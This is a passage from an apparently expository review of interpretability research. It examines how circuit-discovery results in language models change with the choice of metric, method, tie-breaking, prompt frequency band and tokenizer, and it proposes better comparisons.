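The last row depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. When the full model's difference is close to zero, the percentage can be enormous, and some prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The 87% was therefore an average over prompts on which the circuit's behavior varied widely.

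Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so every step was known. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only the positions of the tokens. Setting it to zero destroys that information, so the connection seems necessary. Resampling it from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input. Three discovery algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly when compared with a reference circuit that assumed resampling, as the algorithms did.

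### One copying task and 75 circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task and tokenizer fixed and varied how common the input tokens were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers drew the words, all single lowercase tokens, from one of four frequency bands with matched word lengths. A fifth condition mixed the bands as a control.

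They used five Pythia models and an algorithm called ACDC, which tries removing the connections between components one by one. It leaves a connection out if this changes the output, as measured by KL divergence, by less than a threshold. With three runs per condition, each on fresh prompts, they obtained 75 circuits. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections in both circuits by the number in either:

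$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

| Pythia model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In every model, circuits from different conditions overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same condition, but the circuits worked almost as well on the other conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization. Someone who looked only at the overlap might conclude that the model has a separate mechanism for copying rare words.

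The table also shows that circuits vary even between runs of the same condition. In the largest model, only 21–27% of a condition's connections appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits did about equally well on one another's prompts. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits found on the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. On a second task, the difference reversed in four of the five models, so it doesn't seem to be a general effect of frequency.

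Their main measure of transfer is less convincing than the accuracies in the table. They began with a core of connections common to all five conditions and added those they call band-specific. The additions raised accuracy on other conditions 81–97% as much as on their own condition. But in every model, the reported gain equals the gap in accuracy between the core and the full circuit. This suggests the additions included every connection outside the core, even those shared by several conditions, which would guarantee some of the transfer.

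The researchers also copied hidden states between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time at each model's best layer, such as layer 23 of 24. That late in the network, the state may contain little besides the answer, so copying it could change the output regardless of which mechanism produced the answer.

A better reason to trust the conclusion is that the same procedure can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue token, the correct answer was a word copied from the prompt, and after another, it came from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention and table lookup on the MLPs. Overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule, which transferred almost perfectly, and 0.211 between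 circuits for different rules. The parts specific to one rule did not help on the other.

The one consistent effect of frequency was that the models settled on their final answer in later layers for rare words than for common ones, according to both the logit lens and the tuned lens. The circuits can therefore be interchangeable even though the models process rare and common words somewhat differently.

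A circuit's score can depend more on how researchers run the circuit than on which circuit they choose. In the largest Pythia model, the common core scored about 12% when only its selected connections carried the original activations. It scored about 97% when the researchers also restored every other outgoing connection from the same components. The second test is more common in circuit research, so many published circuits may depend on connections they leave out.

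### Ties, heads and bundles of connections

A comparison can even depend on how the software breaks ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained 8-layer transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs in the proof language Lean. They compared a normal model with a sparse one in which training kept 75% of the weights at zero. After reinforcement learning, they extracted circuits for proofs that both models got right:

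| Compared objects | Overlap | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten attention heads | 0.666 | 0.028 with ties broken at random |
| Top ten groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.155 for random groups weighted by score |

Many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by taking the heads in numerical order. If all 1,024 heads tied in both models, taking the first ten from each would give a perfect overlap of 1, whereas choosing ten at random from each would give about 0.005. Most of the 0.666 overlap came from this numbering, so it is weaker evidence for a common circuit than it appears.

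Some other claims held up better. The researchers extracted three kinds of circuit, including a compact one and a broader one with the surrounding components, from models whose reinforcement learning had started from different checkpoints. For each kind, the models' ranking by circuit size stayed the same when the researchers repeated the extraction or represented attention differently.

They also tested what some of the components do. A proof of "(p and q) or r" combines two simpler proof steps, and its circuit contains components that the circuits for the simpler steps lack. Removing these extra components from the sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. This is evidence that the extra components have a particular function, even though the lists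 of components are hard to compare across models.

### Consistent circuits and specific ones

A circuit can recur across prompts because it explains a task, or because the model needs its components for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both possibilities in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions.

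A task's circuit was the set of units that ranked in the top 10% by estimated importance on at least half of the task's 1,000 prompts. The units were either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or individual MLP neurons. Two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, estimated each unit's importance from signals passed backwards through the model.

| Units | Method | Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
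|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific to a task, and the opposite was true of neuron circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six component circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Setting an entire MLP block to zero is a drastic change, but Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used averages instead. The IOI task was an exception at the neuron level, where removing its circuit didn't change accuracy. Addition was an exception at the component level, where removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of its accuracy, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

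The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A researcher who used a different method for each task could easily mistake the difference in method for a difference in mechanism.

The overlap between two tasks' circuits also depends on whether one counts components or connections. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found much higher overlap when it counted components than when it counted connections, because two tasks can use the same heads but connect them differently. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) therefore measures overlap separately from how well one task's circuit performs another task.

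### An unstable claim or one computation?

When two extractions give different circuits, the original claim about the mechanism may have been unstable, or different sets of components may carry out the same computation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives conditions under which the second explanation must be true. Suppose the right answer leads every other answer by at least $\gamma$ logits, and two sets of connections make contributions that differ by at most $\delta$ for any logit. Switching from one set to the other can then change the lead by at most $2\delta$. If $\delta < \gamma/2$, the top answer stays the same, however little the two sets overlap. The theorem assumes that such sets exist, so experiments are needed to show whether a real model contains them.

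For the copying task, the evidence favours one computation, because the circuits worked across frequency bands and the same procedure found a difference when there were two rules. ACDC may have kept different parts of one redundant mechanism, so the circuits don't show that the model itself contains many complete, separate routes. The backup name movers are more direct evidence of redundancy in a model, because they took over when Wang and colleagues removed the usual heads.

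The first reading is right whenever the claim was about the exact list of components. Breaking ties differently nearly eliminated the 0.666 overlap between heads, and two standard methods mostly disagreed about which components belong to a circuit. Changing the score or the replacement can also change the task itself, as in the example with token positions, so two circuits may differ because they explain different things.

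I think the algorithm proposed for IOI is better supported than its list of 26 heads. The algorithm predicted a new kind of mistake, while much smaller changes affected how well the list performed. The list is still useful for finding where to intervene, as long as nobody treats it as the only possible list.

### Comparing circuits across tokenizers

Suppose researchers looked for the IOI circuit in two models with different tokenizers and found an overlap of 0.4. That overlap alone would not show that the tokenizers made a difference, since the overlap between repeated runs on one Pythia model was 0.385. The researchers would first need to measure how much the circuits vary between runs on each model.

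Another problem is that head 6 in one model needn't correspond to head 6 in another. A layer adds up the outputs of its attention heads, so renumbering the heads doesn't change the model's behaviour. This could have lowered the head overlap between Sheng and Fu's normal and sparse models. The TokSuite models start from the same weights, which may help keep their heads aligned, but researchers would have to check this. If the heads aren't aligned, it would be better to match them by what they do, such as copying a name or detecting a repeated one.

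Scores may also not be comparable between models with different tokenizers. If one tokenizer keeps a name whole and another splits it, a first-token score measures the complete answer in one model and only a fragment in the other. KL divergence compares probabilities over each model's own vocabulary, so the same ACDC threshold can be stricter for one tokenizer than for another. The log-probability of the whole answer is a fairer score.

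The circuit itself may also depend on single-token names. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads mark "John" mostly by its position and less by its token identity. With a two-token name, these heads might have to mark two positions, and the name movers would have to copy the name one token at a time. Modular addition and ordinary addition are already known to depend on which numbers have to fit into one token, so copying names might too.

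Re-splitting text within one model avoids the need to match heads across models. Bayat Makou and colleagues' second task, subject–verb agreement, suits this approach because the answer is always ␣is or ␣are. Researchers could split the nouns into smaller tokens without changing how the answer is scored, then find a circuit for each version and test it on the other version's prompts. If circuits transferred worse between versions than between repeated runs on the same version, that would be much better evidence of a different mechanism than low overlap alone.
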